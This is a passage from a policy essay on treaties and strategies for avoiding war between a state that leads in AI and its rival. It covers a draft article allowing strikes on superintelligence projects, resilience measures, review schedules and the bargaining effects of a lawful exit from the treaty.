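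The draft's Article XII is hard to reconcile with a no-attack pact. It allows "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to try. Another state may then sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must say publicly what would end the operation and may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate.

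A no-attack pact would forbid the missile strike that Article XII permits, so two states couldn't sign both without adding an exception to one. The promise not to attack would then depend on what counts as credible evidence, and a government that wanted war would know what to allege. The executive council would review each strike, but at first it would consist of the most likely attacker and the most likely target. An exception might be safer if it allowed force only after a state had refused to admit inspectors by a fixed deadline, because both sides could see a refusal.

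Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But training a model isn't an actual or imminent armed attack, and the Charter overrides other treaties. A state might be able to consent in advance to strikes on its own territory, although lawyers would argue about that too. The draft also allows force against countries outside the agreement, which haven't consented.

They defend the article by arguing that states frightened enough by superintelligence would use force anyway, so it is better to state the conditions and limits openly. This is reasonable, since great powers may resort to the kind of sabotage MAIM describes whether or not a treaty mentions it. But the argument is a better reason to keep strikes small than to expect the target to tolerate them.

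### Making attack and domination less rewarding

The proposals so far require the two governments to trust or inspect each other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on what one country can do alone. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and isn't meant to win the AI race or slow it.

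Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He wants the United States to avoid falling far behind in AI, improve its intelligence about Chinese progress, and show restraint in using new capabilities so that others don't expect it to subjugate them. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

The bargaining model suggests that the rival's resilience may matter more than the leader's. With the earlier numbers, a rival that has an even chance of winning a war attacks if it expects that chance to fall by about 7 percentage points. If the leader disperses its data centres and lowers the rival's present chance to 40 percent, an expected further fall of about 8 points is still enough for the rival to attack. Protecting the leader makes little difference until the rival's chance is down to about 20 percent,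 when the rival has nothing to gain by attacking. If the rival instead hides its submarines better or finds a second cloud provider, it expects a smaller decline and has less reason to attack.

This gives the leader a reason to want its rival to be hard to dominate, though the leader's officials may not see it that way. China's reluctance to buy advanced American chips frustrates companies that want to sell them, but it also makes China less vulnerable to a supply cut-off that it might feel compelled to fight over.

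Resilience doesn't require inspectors, because neither side has to trust the other's promises. But it can look like preparation for war. A country that has hidden its data centres and stockpiled chips could better survive retaliation if it attacked first, and defences against AI-enabled weapons might weaken its opponent's nuclear deterrent. Resilience also becomes harder to afford as the gap widens. A rival with 5 percent of world output may not be able to build its own version of everything the leader sells.

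### Complaints, reviews and a lawful exit

A pact can also give a worried government an alternative to attacking. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. This process would be more useful after an unexplained power cut than for a complaint about ten years of economic growth, because the growth needs no explanation.

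Arbitration has a similar limit. A tribunal could decide whether a supplier had given enough notice, but a pact would give the tribunal no standard for how much power was too much. A frightened state may also refuse to arbitrate, as Sparta did.

Regular reviews would let the two governments adjust their terms as the balance changed. Scher and colleagues propose one every three years because AI changes so quickly, whereas the main nuclear treaty has one every five. In the fifteen-year scenario, the leader would have 31, 44, 59, 72 and 82 percent of world output at successive three-yearly reviews, and 40, 63 and 82 percent at five-yearly ones. Two three-yearly reviews would take place before the leader passed half, compared with only one five-yearly review.

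A review lets the rival ask for better terms but doesn't oblige the leader to agree. The rival has more bargaining power if it can lawfully leave the agreement.

A lawful exit could prevent an early attack by letting the rival wait without giving up the option of fighting later. Suppose breaking the pact costs the rival 0.5, or half a year's worth of everything in dispute, but it can leave without penalty after twelve months' notice. During that year the leader gives it half of what is in dispute. Attacking at once is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Giving notice is worth

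0.5 + 9 × (p − 0.1)

where p is the rival's chance of winning when the year is over. It prefers to give notice if p will be above 0.43. Without a lawful exit, attacking a year later would still cost the rival the penalty of 0.5, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 today. It would then attack at once unless it expected p to stay above 0.48. The exit therefore prevents an attack when the rival expects a moderate decline, but not when it expects a steep one.

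A longer notice period gives diplomats more time, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack without notice, because the rival keeps getting weaker while it waits. Giving notice also warns the leader, which may attack first or cut off the rival's computing. The pact could reduce that danger by requiring the leader to keep supplying essential services throughout the notice period.

War has followed some withdrawals from treaties but not others. In 1945 the Soviet Union told Japan it would not renew their neutrality pact, then attacked before the pact expired. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and other governments responded with sanctions instead of an invasion.

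Scher and colleagues' draft also lets a state withdraw with twelve months' notice, but that state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states may still attack it afterwards if it pursues superintelligence. This fits their aim of preventing superintelligence anywhere, but it also means a state determined to build it would do better to stay in the agreement and cheat.

### The fifteen-year scenario again

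The proposals would leave the rival in quite different positions at the end of the scenario:

| Agreement or policy | The rival's position in year fifteen, if it works | What the rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare no-attack pact | Under 5% of world output, and dependent on the leader | Whether the leader has attacked |
| Wider ban | The same share, with protection against a sudden cut-off | Cut-offs, but few covert campaigns |
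| Shared gains | 20% of world output | Payments so far, but not future ones |
| Credible restraint | Under 5%, with less fear for its survival | Laws and hostage chips, but not secret models |
| Halt to AI progress | Probably a larger share, because the leader grows more slowly | Most large computing sites, but not all research |
| Resilience | Perhaps under 5%, with its own suppliers and a safer arsenal | Its own preparations |

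A rival might reasonably want all of these, but putting them in one treaty could weaken the promise not to attack. If the pact made non-interference an essential provision, one proven influence campaign could be a material breach, and the other government could then lawfully cancel the ban on attack. If the same rule were in a separate treaty, breaking it would not release either government from the no-attack pact.

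A narrow pact has other advantages. The two governments could sign it without exchanging money or secrets, and each could see for itself whether the other had kept it. It would also reduce the fear of surprise attack. Most importantly, it would forbid the worst outcome, nuclear war. A country that has become poor and dependent may recover, or the leading country may elect a kinder government, but nobody can reverse a nuclear war. Negotiators who delayed a ban on attack until they had agreed on how to distribute the world's future income might get neither agreement.

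The rival can fairly object that its promise not to attack is one of the few things it has to trade, and that the promise is worth most while the leader is still vulnerable. If it makes a permanent promise in the first year, it will have little left to offer in the sixth, when the leader already produces 44 percent of world output.

One compromise is a pact that forbids only attack and must be renewed every three years. The governments could negotiate each renewal alongside separate agreements on cut-offs and shared gains, so the leader would have a reason to keep offering something. Each renewal would also be dangerous, so the ban should continue for some months if talks fail. By the third renewal, in the ninth year, the leader would produce 59 percent of world output and might no longer offer much for the rival's signature. The rival would therefore need its own chips, copied model weights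 and well-hidden submarines before then.
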